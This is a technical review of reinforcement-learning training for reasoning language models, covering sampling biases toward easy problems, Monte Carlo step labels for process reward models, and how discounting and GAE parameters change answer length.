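The last column follows *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* The middle row has an odd property, which Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly. If K of N attempts succeed, and the program skips the problem when K is 0, then

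$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)\Big]=\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

With one attempt, the fraction is 1 and the objective is p. As N grows, the fraction approaches 1/p and the objective approaches log p. Extra samples normally just reduce noise, but here they also change the objective. At eight attempts, the 5 per cent problem already gets 6.7 times the weight REINFORCE would give it.

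Tajwar and colleagues consider log p the principled target because maximum likelihood, the standard method in supervised learning, also maximises the log of a probability. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* disputes this, arguing that log p has no natural reading as a maximum likelihood estimate when a problem has many correct answers, and that there is no reason to prefer any rescaling to p itself. The checker's verdicts don't determine which target to use, so whoever writes the sampling code ends up deciding how much hard problems count.

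### Giving hard problems more attempts

The tilt toward easy problems was already large in the datasets of 2023 and 2024. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined part of MetaMathQA, a popular training set of answers from GPT-3.5. That part had no new answers for 51.1 per cent of the hardest training problems. These problems were the largest of five difficulty groups in the original set but accounted for only 10.5 per cent of the new answers.

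They then built three training sets of about 590,000 answers each, using the same problems, the same checker and the same model to write the answers. The first used equal attempts per problem. The second aimed for 40 correct answers to every problem, and the third kept more answers the more often the model failed. These are the average scores on six mathematical benchmarks after training:

| Model trained | Equal attempts | Equal correct answers | More for harder problems |
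|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

This is close to a clean counterfactual test, and the sampling rule clearly mattered for the two weaker models. For the stronger ones the gain was about a point. Tong and colleagues suspect that those models had already learned most of what they could from these problems. Favouring hard problems also lowered all four models' scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The correction required about 150 million sampled answers, and a version that needed less sampling, guaranteeing only one correct answer per hard problem, hardly helped.

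Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *DAST*, using Llama-3.1-8B, that repeated rounds of self-training make the imbalance worse. They got better results by taking more samples of the harder problems, but a balanced mix beat one dominated by hard problems. They suggest that too many hard examples damage the model's existing abilities. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) increases the number of attempts in stages, from 2 per problem to 10, then to 100 for the problems that remain difficult.

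Tajwar and colleagues changed only the divisor, from the number of attempts to the number of successes. On a maze task, their method with 4 attempts per maze beat an ordinary policy gradient method with 128. They also trained a small language model on GSM8K for up to 50 passes and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k fell a great deal during training with both ordinary policy gradients and GRPO, while the new method kept it above the starting model's level for much of the run. With two larger models and four benchmarks, the new method improved pass@k over the starting model in seven of eight cases. The maze result is the most striking, but the network had only about 3 million parameters.

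Another practice, part of a method called DAPO, discards every group of answers that are all right or all wrong and draws new problems until the batch is full. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this narrows training to problems of middling difficulty. With eight attempts per problem, DAPO would discard a problem the model solves 5 per cent of the time in about 66 per cent of cases, one it solves 90 per cent of the time in 43 per cent of cases, and one it solves half the time in less than 1 per cent. The objection seems overstated, because uniform groups add nothing to the update, and replacing them makes the update larger without changing the balance between problems. *Reinforce-Ada* gives hard problems more attempts, which does help them produce a usable signal.

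Some developers neglect hard problems on purpose, although this preference doesn't come from the checker. *HS-STaR* (2025) moves its sampling budget to problems at the edge of the model's ability, after finding that training on only the easiest or only the hardest problems gave much worse results. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), which trains models for robots and other embodied systems, leaves out every task on which all attempts failed, to keep early training away from tasks far beyond the model's ability.

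### Right answers with faulty reasoning

More attempts at hard problems also produce more lucky guesses. Suppose that on any problem, 3 attempts in 100 reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Faulty reasoning then accounts for one in thirty kept answers on a problem with a 90 per cent success rate, but three in five on a problem with a 5 per cent success rate. If both problems get the same number of attempts, about 6 per cent of all the kept answers have faulty reasoning. Keeping equal numbers of answers from each problem raises that share to about 32 per cent.

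*AdaSTaR* (2025) found that steering self-training towards harder examples raised the rate of false positives, meaning right answers with bad reasoning, by an average of 9 per cent across four datasets. Its method therefore holds back the harder examples until the model is ready for them.

Correct answers with flawed reasoning are common even without such steering. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the language model Claude judge a sample of 2,000 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flawed reasoning in 26 per cent of the correct ones. They add a second filter, which uses a model to score individual reasoning steps and drops the correct answers with the weakest steps. Dropping half of the correct answers this way removed 66 per cent of the flawed ones, which lowers the flawed share of those that remain only from 26 to about 18 per cent. The filter ranks right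 and wrong answers separately, because ranking them together could upset the balance between them.

### Why the kept answers are short

Selection can also make a model's answers shorter. Suppose a model uses a short method and a long method equally often on a problem, and the short one passes the check 80 per cent of the time and the long one 40 per cent. Two-thirds of the kept answers are then short. If the model learns to reproduce the share it sees in each round, the short method's share of kept answers rises to 80 per cent in the second round and 89 per cent in the third. The checker is meant to produce this shift when the long method really is less reliable for that problem, but not when long answers fail for some outside reason, such as a token limit.

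Answers can also get shorter even if length has no effect on success within any single problem. Suppose the easy problem from before takes 100 tokens and the hard one takes 900. The average attempt is 500 tokens, but the average kept answer is about 142, because nearly all kept answers come from the easy problem. Keeping equal numbers from each problem would bring the average back to 500.

*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that wrong answers were generally much longer than right ones, but such a comparison can't show whether the long methods were worse or the problems were harder. *LSPO* (2025), a study of filtering by length, found that shorter answers scored higher during training, but that models trained mainly on them did not keep the advantage on test problems. One would expect this if short answers scored well mostly because the problems were easy.

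Xue and colleagues report that their model's answers to hard questions were shorter than the reference solutions. The answers were about the same length at every level of difficulty, which suggests that the prompts set their length and that the filter may not be the main cause. When the researchers prompted the model with longer worked examples of matching difficulty, accuracy on the benchmarks it had trained for reached 41.9 per cent, compared with 35.6 to 38.9 per cent with examples from a single level.

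Other developers select for brevity on purpose. *SEER* (2025) drops correct answers whose reasoning is much longer than the median, because a few looping or rambling answers can dominate the training compute and what the model learns. The shorter style is intended, but if the cutoff is the same for all problems, it will still remove more answers to problems that need long ones.

### Variety among the kept answers

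In theory, a correctness check doesn't favor one correct answer over another. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) shows that ideal reweighting by a right-or-wrong reward multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, so a method used in 2 per cent of a model's correct answers would still be used in 2 per cent of them afterwards. But real training uses only a sample of answers. If the program keeps seven correct answers, there is an 87 per cent chance that none of them uses the rare method, and a method missing from the data may become rarer still in the next round. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the method can disappear without ever producing a bad result.

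In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) tested whether more sampling solves this. They used programming problems that Qwen3-4B had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They compared independent samples with samples in which the model first listed different approaches and then followed each one. The scores below are pass@8 percentages averaged over two held-out benchmarks.

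| Training data | pass@8 |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.9 |
| 4 independent samples, correct ones kept | 1.1 |
| 64 independent samples, correct ones kept | 1.8 |
| 4 listed approaches, correct ones kept | 7.6 |
| 4 listed approaches, only incorrect ones kept | 5.4 |

Drawing sixteen times as many independent samples helped a little, but listing approaches to try helped far more. Even wrong answers from varied approaches made better training data than right answers from independent samples. The same checker judged different sets of answers, so the comparison is mostly about sampling and less about the filter. Still, on problems this hard, choosing which approaches to try mattered more than choosing which answers to keep.

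Training on kept answers does not always reduce variety. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained a small model on GSM8K either with GRPO or by imitating the shortest correct answer out of eight. Over three runs of each, the number of different final answers per problem rose by 0.56 with imitation and fell by 1.30 with GRPO. Much of that gap reflects accuracy, because each problem has one right answer and a less accurate model produces more different wrong ones. But correct solutions were also more varied after imitation, with a share of distinct three-word sequences of 0.51, compared with 0.44 after GRPO. Cutting all solutions to the same length barely changed this difference.

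Despite the variety, imitation left the model slightly less accurate on GSM8K. On hard competition problems, its pass@1, pass@2 and pass@4 were 3 to 3.5 points lower than the starting model's. The usual extra weight on easy problems is unlikely to explain the loss, because the procedure kept at most one answer per problem at a time, which removed most of that weight.

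## Scoring reasoning steps by sampled continuations

A final-answer checker gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation, so some developers use process reward models, which score each step of a solution. People can label the steps, as they did for PRM800K, a public dataset of solutions to competition problems, but this is slow and expensive. Many developers instead estimate each step's label by having a model continue the solution from that step and scoring the results with the final-answer checker they already have. The labels therefore depend on how well that particular model can finish a partial solution.

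### How a step gets its label

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) scores each reasoning step with a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning an estimate from random samples. A program cuts a solution off after a step, has a model called the completer write the rest several times, and compares each final answer with the known one. The step's soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one continuation does and 0 otherwise. A process reward model trained on these labels can score new steps without further sampling, either to choose between finished answers or to reward a policy step by step.

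These labels can be useful. In *Math-Shepherd*, PPO with step rewards raised the accuracy of a small model, Mistral-7B, from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

The hard label is based on the idea that a right answer shouldn't follow from a wrong step, so a single successful continuation is enough to label every step before the cut correct. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adopts this rule, explicitly setting aside false positives, and uses a binary search to find the error in a wrong solution. The search samples continuations from the midpoint, moves to the second half if any succeeds and to the first half if none does, and repeats. This takes far fewer samples than testing every step, but if all the continuations from a correct first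 half happen to fail, the search will label a correct step as the error.

### What eight continuations measure

Let p be the chance that the completer reaches the right answer from a given step. Averaged over repeated sampling, the two labels are

$$\text{soft}=p,\qquad \text{hard}=1-(1-p)^N$$

The hard label therefore estimates pass@N from that point in the solution. Neither formula includes the step's correctness, which affects the labels only through p.

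Suppose a step contains a slip that the completer notices and repairs 10 per cent of the time. With eight continuations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, so the hard label marks the flawed step correct 57 per cent of the time. Now take a sound step on a problem so hard that the completer finishes it only 5 per cent of the time. All eight continuations fail with probability 0.95⁸, so the label marks this step wrong 66 per cent of the time. More samples reduce one error and increase the other:

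| Step | Success per continuation | Marked correct, N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed but repairable | 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Sound, on a hard problem | 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |

The flawed step does better at every sample size. Soft labels don't help, since with unlimited samples they converge to 0.10 for the flawed step and 0.05 for the sound one. A stricter threshold accepts the flawed step less often but rejects the sound one more often. If a step needs two successes out of eight, the flawed step passes 19 per cent of the time, but the sound one fails 94 per cent of the time.

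Rewarding a policy with these labels would encourage it to tolerate errors that it usually repairs later and to avoid sound steps on problems it seldom finishes. Both tendencies are procedure-induced if they change with the completer while the answer key stays the same. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) come close to testing whether the labels themselves change in this way. They used seven completers to assign hard labels to the same human-checked steps. Agreement with the human labels ranged from 61 to 67 per cent, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.52 to 0.70. The largest completer, a 32-billion-parameter model, agreed with the human labels less often than a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model did. A stronger completer can finish more hard problems, but it can also reach the correct answer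 after more bad steps.

### The Qwen team's comparison

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, measured how these labels affect a reward model. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on hard Monte Carlo labels from eight continuations, step labels from a larger language model acting as a judge, and the human labels in PRM800K.

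They evaluated the reward models on ProcessBench and by best-of-8 selection. ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions checked by people, and for each one a reward model must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones, averaged here over four sets of problems. In best-of-8 selection, the reward model picks one of eight answers to each question, and its score is the percentage of picks with the right final answer, averaged over seven benchmarks. The table also gives the two kinds of accuracy for the olympiad problems in ProcessBench.

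| Step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Olympiad: first error found | Olympiad: flawless solutions accepted | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.7% | 41.3% | 65.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 24.7% | 97.1% | 65.3 |
| Human | 264,000 | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% | 64.9 |

On olympiad problems, the model trained on Monte Carlo labels rejected most of the flawless solutions and still missed most of the errors. It may have rejected so many partly because a flawless solution has to pass at every step. If each of the first three steps leaves the completer a 5 per cent chance of reaching the correct answer, all three get a hard label of 1 only about 4 per cent of the time. On grade-school problems, where completers seldom fail, the same model had the highest F1 of the three, 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the judge.

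The Monte Carlo and judge versions used the same questions and solutions, so the gap between them comes from the labels. The human labels covered fewer solutions and only MATH problems, which makes their lead on harder problems more impressive but the comparison less controlled. Neither comparison is quite the counterfactual test, because the judge and the human labelers also replaced the answer checker as the source of judgement.

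A reward model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s own dataset erred in the other direction. It accepted 93.8 per cent of the flawless olympiad solutions but found the first error in only 7.4 per cent of the flawed ones. Monte Carlo labelling can make a reward model extremely lenient or extremely strict, depending on the problems and the completer.

### Why the order reversed

Best-of-8 ranks the three label sources in the opposite order from ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. They checked a random sample of correct answers by hand and found that faulty steps became more common as the problems got harder. Best-of-8 counts a correct answer as a success even if its steps are faulty, which gives tolerant reward models an advantage over strict ones that reject such answers.

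Tests on such answers fit this explanation. ProcessBench includes 259 solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer to problems from Omni-MATH, a set of very hard competition questions. The reward model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels located the error in 1.2 per cent of these solutions, while the one trained on human labels located it in 28.2 per cent.

The reversal is fragile. Only one point separates the three models on best-of-8, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2, higher than all three. The model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels came last on both measures, with an F1 of 28.9 and a best-of-8 score of 64.3. High tolerance may help a reward model in best-of-8, but it evidently doesn't guarantee a good score.

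The method of combining step scores also affects the ranking. Zhang and colleagues ranked answers by the product of their step scores, which makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct. But a Monte Carlo score already predicts the final result, so multiplying the scores counts the same risk many times. If every step of two solutions scores 0.9, the product is 0.59 for a solution with 5 steps and 0.12 for one with 20. The shorter solution wins although both predictions are the same, and no labeler asked for short solutions. Using only the last step's score worked much better for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or the minimum worked better for the other two kinds. The Monte Carlo model therefore came first on best-of-8 even though the product suited it poorly.

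### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues then applied a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agree on where the first error is. This left about 40 per cent of the 860,000 examples. Training on the filtered set gave a much better ProcessBench score than training on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about the same score as training on the judge's labels for the full set, but best-of-8 scores barely changed.

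At that scale, the judge may have been responsible for most of the result. The evidence for the combination is stronger in a larger run, where the filter reduced 3 million examples to 1.5 million. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 73.5, while the judge scored 61.2 when prompted to find errors itself. The model also scored 67.6 on best-of-8, beating the majority vote, so the two measures need not conflict once the labels improve. Hard and soft labels performed about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that soft labels make correct and incorrect steps harder to tell apart because they give many correct steps scores below 1.

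The filter also introduces a selection effect. When the completer can't reach the correct answer from a sound step, the Monte Carlo label of 0 conflicts with the judge's label, so the filter drops the whole solution. This removes a wrong label but also an example of sound work on a hard problem, much as rejection sampling leaves fewer hard problems in the data.

### Attempts to correct the labels

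Other researchers have tried to remove the completer's influence without relying on a large judge for every step. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) first used ProcessBench and several completers to find where labeling errors occur. Labels that placed the first mistake too early were concentrated on questions the completer rarely solved. For a strong completer, labels that placed the first mistake too late were concentrated on questions the completer usually solved, where it could recover from a mistake.

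Ding and colleagues correct a step's score by dividing the share of its continuations that succeed by the completer's success rate on the whole question, with a maximum of 1. If the completer solves a question 20 per cent of the time, a step that lowers the chance to 10 per cent gets 0.5, and a step that leaves it unchanged gets 1. They apply these softer labels only close to the apparent error, because the true error often lies a step or two earlier. A sound step whose continuations all fail still gets 0, a problem they partly avoid by training only on questions the completer solves fairly often.

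Xie and colleagues tried to keep repaired errors from raising a step's score. A small language model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step under test, and if so, the program counts that success as a failure. In a second stage, the reward model rescores its own training data, replaces any label that differs from its score by more than a set threshold, and trains again. In one of their examples, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The ordinary Monte Carlo model gave that step 88.9 out of 100, and the final model gave it 35.8. In another, the ordinary model gave 40.3 to a correct conversion of a base-3 number to 23, and the final model gave it 89.1.

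Across ProcessBench as a whole, the improvement was lopsided:

| Reward model | Average F1 | Olympiad: first error found | Olympiad: flawless solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, ordinary Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 12.6% | 60.1% |
| With repaired errors discounted | 44.3 | 22.5% | 61.2% |
| With relabelling as well | 57.4 | 35.8% | 60.5% |
| Ding and colleagues, 101,000 examples | 56.8 | 44.9% | 45.4% |
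| Ding and colleagues, 197,000 examples | 59.1 | 44.2% | 47.8% |
| Human labels | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, consensus filter | 73.5 | 55.7% | 85.5% |

Both corrections matched or slightly beat human labels on average F1, but almost entirely by finding more errors. They did little to change how often correct olympiad solutions were marked wrong. A judge can detect a repair in the text of a continuation, but the text of a failed continuation doesn't show whether the earlier step caused the failure. Only the consensus filter, which used a strong judge on every step, did well on both correct and incorrect solutions. It also used several times more data than the others, so the judge may not explain the whole difference.

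Another option is to filter whole solutions by their Monte Carlo scores. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 565,000 solutions to problems with images, with 16 continuations per step. Hard labels marked only 3.6 per cent of the steps as wrong. They argue that steps marked correct after very few successes behave like mislabeled steps. They ranked solutions by whether each mixed right and wrong steps and by how often continuations from the supposedly right steps succeeded. The top-ranked tenth of the data trained a reward model about as well as the full set.

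*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), from the same group, addresses sampling noise. Two successes out of 16 are compatible with true success rates from about 2 to 38 per cent, yet ordinary training treats the result as exactly 12.5 per cent. The paper's model predicts a distribution over success rates and learns from the count itself. Across four base models, this improved selection among 16 answers by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average. The method treats the label as a success rate and estimates it more carefully, but does not try to measure correctness.

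*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses no continuations. It infers step scores from the final results of complete solutions, assuming that a solution is right only if every step is. The method's average F1 was 64.3, and it fell only to about 62 when the researchers replaced a fifth of the correct training solutions with flawed ones that still reached the right answer. The method needs no completer, but it still depends on the answer checker.

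Some tolerance would remain even with perfect step labels. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that most steps in PRM800K are correct, because even a failed solution usually contains many good steps. Standard training on such unbalanced data tends to make a model predict "correct" too often, and the paper finds this pattern across existing process reward models. Developers therefore can't assume that Monte Carlo labels caused a reward model's tolerance.

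Most of this evidence concerns reward models that find errors or choose between finished answers. Xie and colleagues did not use theirs in reinforcement learning, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues report training a policy on theirs. A policy trained on such a reward model would probably pick up the same two preferences, but this is unproven.

### Credit for lucky guesses

Monte Carlo labels are no better than a final-answer checker at detecting a correct guess. Once a solution has stated the right answer without justification, nearly every continuation repeats it, so the unsupported step gets a label close to 1.

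*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, from September 2026, argues that ordinary GRPO makes the problem worse because it gives the largest advantages to rare correct answers. On a question the model can't yet solve, such an answer may well be a guess. The paper classifies 55.95 per cent of a common set of about 7,500 MATH training problems as guessable because their answers come from a limited range, such as small whole numbers or simple fractions.

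That figure overstates the danger because it includes whole-number answers from −100 to 100, a range in which a random guess is right only 0.5 per cent of the time. But about a quarter of the problems have whole-number answers between −10 and 10, and sixteen random guesses in that range include the right answer 54 per cent of the time. The paper also reports 20.6 per cent accuracy for picking at random from the ten most common answers. This appears to be the share of problems those ten answers cover, so a single random pick would be right about 2 per cent of the time.

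The proposed fix, SignBalance, gives every correct answer the same advantage and scales the penalties for wrong answers to balance the positive advantages in each group. On a model with half a billion parameters, it averaged 36.6 over eight benchmarks, compared with 34.2 for GRPO. Most of the gain came from tests with few possible answers, including 6.3 points on SAT mathematics and 5.9 on AQuA, a multiple-choice test. On MATH-500, where answers are free-form, it lost 3 points. With a model six times larger, the average gain shrank to 1 point.

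These gains probably do not come from giving guesses less credit. The paper also tested Liu and colleagues' version of GRPO, which divides by neither length nor spread. That version gives rare successes much less extra weight, so guesses should do less damage. Yet its overall average was 34.2, the same as GRPO's, and it did no better than GRPO on the four tests with few possible answers. The SAT scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the 6.3-point gain on that test amounts to four questions.

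The argument also has a gap, because dividing by the spread enlarges rewards and penalties within a group by the same factor, so it doesn't make guessing more attractive than reasoning on any one question. It gives more weight to questions with rare successes, where guesses make up a larger share of the successes. The paper acknowledges that it did not measure whether reasoning improved.

### The case for the labels as value estimates

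Labels have so far been judged by whether they match the correctness of a step. But the soft label is an unbiased estimate of p, the completer's chance of success. It is a value function measured by sampling, and the flawed step with a value of 0.10 really is a better place for that completer to continue from than the sound step with a value of 0.05. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use "process reward model" for both step correctness and future success, which accounts for some of the disagreement.

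Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that future success is the better target. A model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer, so they reward each step for how much it changes the chance of success. If Q₀ is that chance before the first step and Qₕ the chance after step h, the rewards over H steps add up to

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(Q_h-Q_{h-1}\big)=Q_H-Q_0$$

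At the end of the solution, Q_H is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Q₀ is the same for every solution to a question, so the total ranks finished solutions exactly as the answer checker does. A slip that cuts the chance of a right answer from 0.6 to 0.1 lowers the total by 0.5, and a repair that restores the chance raises it by the same amount, so the policy gains nothing from making a mistake in order to fix it.

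Rewarding every step with the raw success probability does not have this property. A policy with a 90 per cent chance of success could add ten idle steps and gain 9 more units of reward. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove more generally that the change in success probability under any policy can serve as an optimal process reward, while the raw probability can lead to worse behaviour.

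In theory, then, the choice of completer affects how quickly a policy learns but not which solutions are best, though it matters a good deal in practice. Setlur and colleagues show that measuring progress with the policy itself gives the same update as rewarding final answers alone. A very strong completer almost always succeeds whatever the step, and a very weak one almost always fails, so neither can distinguish good steps from bad. With a suitable completer, reinforcement learning needed between a sixth and a fifth as many samples as with a reward model that scored only final answers, and its final accuracy was more than 6 per cent higher.

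Continuations can also replace the value network in PPO. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) sample continuations from the current policy at each step and use their average result as the value. They prove that the policy gradient stays unbiased even with one continuation per step, while extra continuations reduce the noise. PPO's value network was barely better than chance at ranking alternative steps. Their method changed only PPO's advantage estimate, and it beat PPO on GSM8K and MATH and reached the other methods' best results in as little as a third of the time.

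This defence holds only for the policy and sampling settings that produced the continuations. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) adds that even feeding the same text back into the model can differ slightly from resuming the original run. The mismatch is much larger with a fixed dataset of labels. As a policy learns to solve harder problems, sound steps that it can now continue to a solution keep the low scores they got from a weaker completer.

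## Discounting and length limits

A checker usually scores an answer at the end, often thousands of tokens after the reasoning that determined the score. PPO therefore needs a rule for passing the reward back to earlier tokens. The discount factor γ and a second factor, λ, control this rule, and both can change the length of a model's answers even when no labeler cares about length. A limit on answer length can have the same effect, because it can cut an answer off before it contains anything the checker can score.

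### What γ and λ do

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every token of delay. With γ = 0.999, a reward keeps 37 per cent of its value over 1,000 tokens and 2 per cent over 4,000. This changes which behaviour is best. If a careful method solves a problem 80 per cent of the time in 4,000 tokens, and a rushed one solves it 30 per cent of the time in 1,000, their discounted values are about 0.015 and 0.11. The rushed method's value is more than seven times higher, even if every estimate is exact.

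The other factor, λ, belongs to generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the usual way to compute advantages in PPO. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define it as

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here sₜ is the text so far, rₜ the reward at token t, and V the value function. With γ = 1, δ is the change in the expected result after one token. If λ is also 1, the sum reduces to the final reward minus V(sₜ), which is right on average but noisy. A lower λ reduces the noise by giving less weight to later changes.

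If V is exact, a λ below 1 does no harm. A step that raises the chance of success from 20 to 80 per cent gets a δ of 0.6 immediately, and the later δs average zero, so their weights don't matter on average. But if V stays at 0.5 throughout a correct answer, the only nonzero δ comes at the end. With λ = 0.95, a step 100 tokens earlier gets 0.95¹⁰⁰ of it, or about 0.6 per cent. Schulman and colleagues note that a γ below 1 biases the policy gradient however good the value function is, while a λ below 1 does so only if the value function is inaccurate. In their experiments with simulated robots, the best λ was much lower than the best γ.

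Discounting can be seen as a biased estimate of an undiscounted goal or as an estimate of a discounted one. The usual code matches neither exactly because it leaves out a discount factor, an omission that Nota and Thomas studied. Developers of language models mostly avoid the issue by setting the discount factor γ to 1, but many have kept λ = 0.95, a default from robot simulations and video games.

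### PPO's collapse on long reasoning

That default became a problem when models began to write long chains of thought, the reasoning that comes before a final answer. In the ByteDance study *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. Their checker graded only the final answer, so it did not favour short responses. Yet responses became much shorter as soon as training began, and scores fell on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

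One of the two common practices that Yuan and colleagues blame is training the value function with λ = 0.95. Each training target then combines the value function's own predictions with the final reward, which counts for less the further a token is from the end. In an answer of several thousand tokens, the targets for early tokens contain almost no information about whether the answer was right.

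The other practice is to initialize the value function as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give low scores to unfinished ones. When it serves as a value function, its estimate rises as the answer gets longer, so each new token appears to improve the answer. Yuan and colleagues found larger advantages for earlier tokens and concluded that this made the model favour them and stop sooner.

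The explanation has gaps. With λ = 0.95, an advantage mostly reflects roughly the next 20 tokens. If the estimate rises by a steady 0.001 per token, nearly every token gets the same bonus of about 0.02. Early tokens get more only if the estimate rises fastest at the start. It is also unclear why a bonus for continuing should make answers shorter.

The fixes are better evidence. Before training the policy, Yuan and colleagues trained the value function on answers from a fixed policy, with λ = 1 so that it learned from the actual rewards, and the collapse in length disappeared. During the main training, they kept λ at 1 for the value function and used 0.95 only for the policy's advantages. With both fixes and a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the model scored 48.8 on AIME 2024, compared with 38.9 for GRPO.

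*VAPO* (2025) presents a later ByteDance system that includes both repairs, and tests it with each one removed in turn. The table gives AIME scores from the two studies. The studies used different settings, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Training | Yuan and colleagues | *VAPO* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| All repairs except value pretraining | – | 11 |
| All repairs except separate λ values | 29.4 | 33 |
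| All repairs | 41.9 | 60 |

The value function's starting point evidently mattered most. The effect of the fading reward is harder to judge from the first column. The run that scored 29.4 matches, on three of four measures, a run in which λ was also 1 for the policy. If they are the same run, the drop from 41.9 comes from noisier policy updates and doesn't measure the effect of fading. *VAPO* provides better evidence because it attributes a 27-point drop to the reward signal decaying.

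A policy λ of 1, which removes all decay from the policy's advantages, scored only 29.4 in Yuan and colleagues' tests, compared with 41.3 for 0.95 and 41.9 for 0.99. They argue that a separately trained value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. That is true when the value function serves only as a baseline, but with λ below 1 its predictions also replace part of the reward, so errors in those predictions can bias the gradient.

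*VAPO* sets the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(0.05l), where l is the length of the answer in tokens. The advantage then has a horizon of about 5 per cent of the answer, which is 20 tokens in an answer of 400 and 500 tokens in one of 10,000. Removing this adjustment lowered the score by 15 points. Even with it, the final reward has a weight of only about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths, in the first token's advantage. Early reasoning still gets nearly all its credit through the value function, so the method depends on how accurate that function is.

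### Whether wrong answers make a model write more

Yuan and colleagues saw PPO shorten answers. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it can also lengthen them, depending on whether the answers are right. Their theorem concerns an answer of T tokens with a single reward r at the end, γ = 1 and no value after the answer ends. R is the reward minus the value function's last prediction, and ε is the most that the value estimate can change from one token to the next. For λ below 1 and long answers, the average loss is proportional to

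$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}+O\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

The last δ equals R and contributes to every token's advantage, with a weight that shrinks by a factor of λ for each token further from the end. When the proof sums the advantages, these weights add up to about 1/(1 − λ), and PPO's loss divides the total by T. For a wrong answer with R = −0.5 and λ = 0.95, the main term of the loss is 0.1 at 100 tokens and 0.01 at 1,000. Because training minimises the loss, Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer answers when the reward is negative. They conclude that it favours short answers when the reward is positive, since the loss is then most negative for those.

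A smaller loss isn't itself a preference, because the update makes each sampled answer more or less likely according to its advantages, not by comparing its loss with another answer's. A long wrong answer still becomes less likely. But if all the sampled answers are wrong, the update pushes short ones down harder than long ones, which can shift probability towards length.

This effect comes from combining λ with a separate choice, dividing the loss by the number of tokens, T. The reward reaches only the last few dozen tokens, so the advantages add up to about R/(1 − λ) at any length. Dividing that sum by T makes it depend on length. With λ = 1, the sum instead grows in proportion to T, and the division cancels the growth.

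The error term is another weakness, because its bound doesn't shrink as answers get longer, while the main term does. The theorem guarantees the sign of the loss only while T is below |R|/ε. If the value estimate can move by ε = 0.001 per token and R is −0.5, the guarantee ends at 500 tokens, which is much shorter than most reasoning. The effect could well persist beyond that point, since errors in opposite directions may cancel, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

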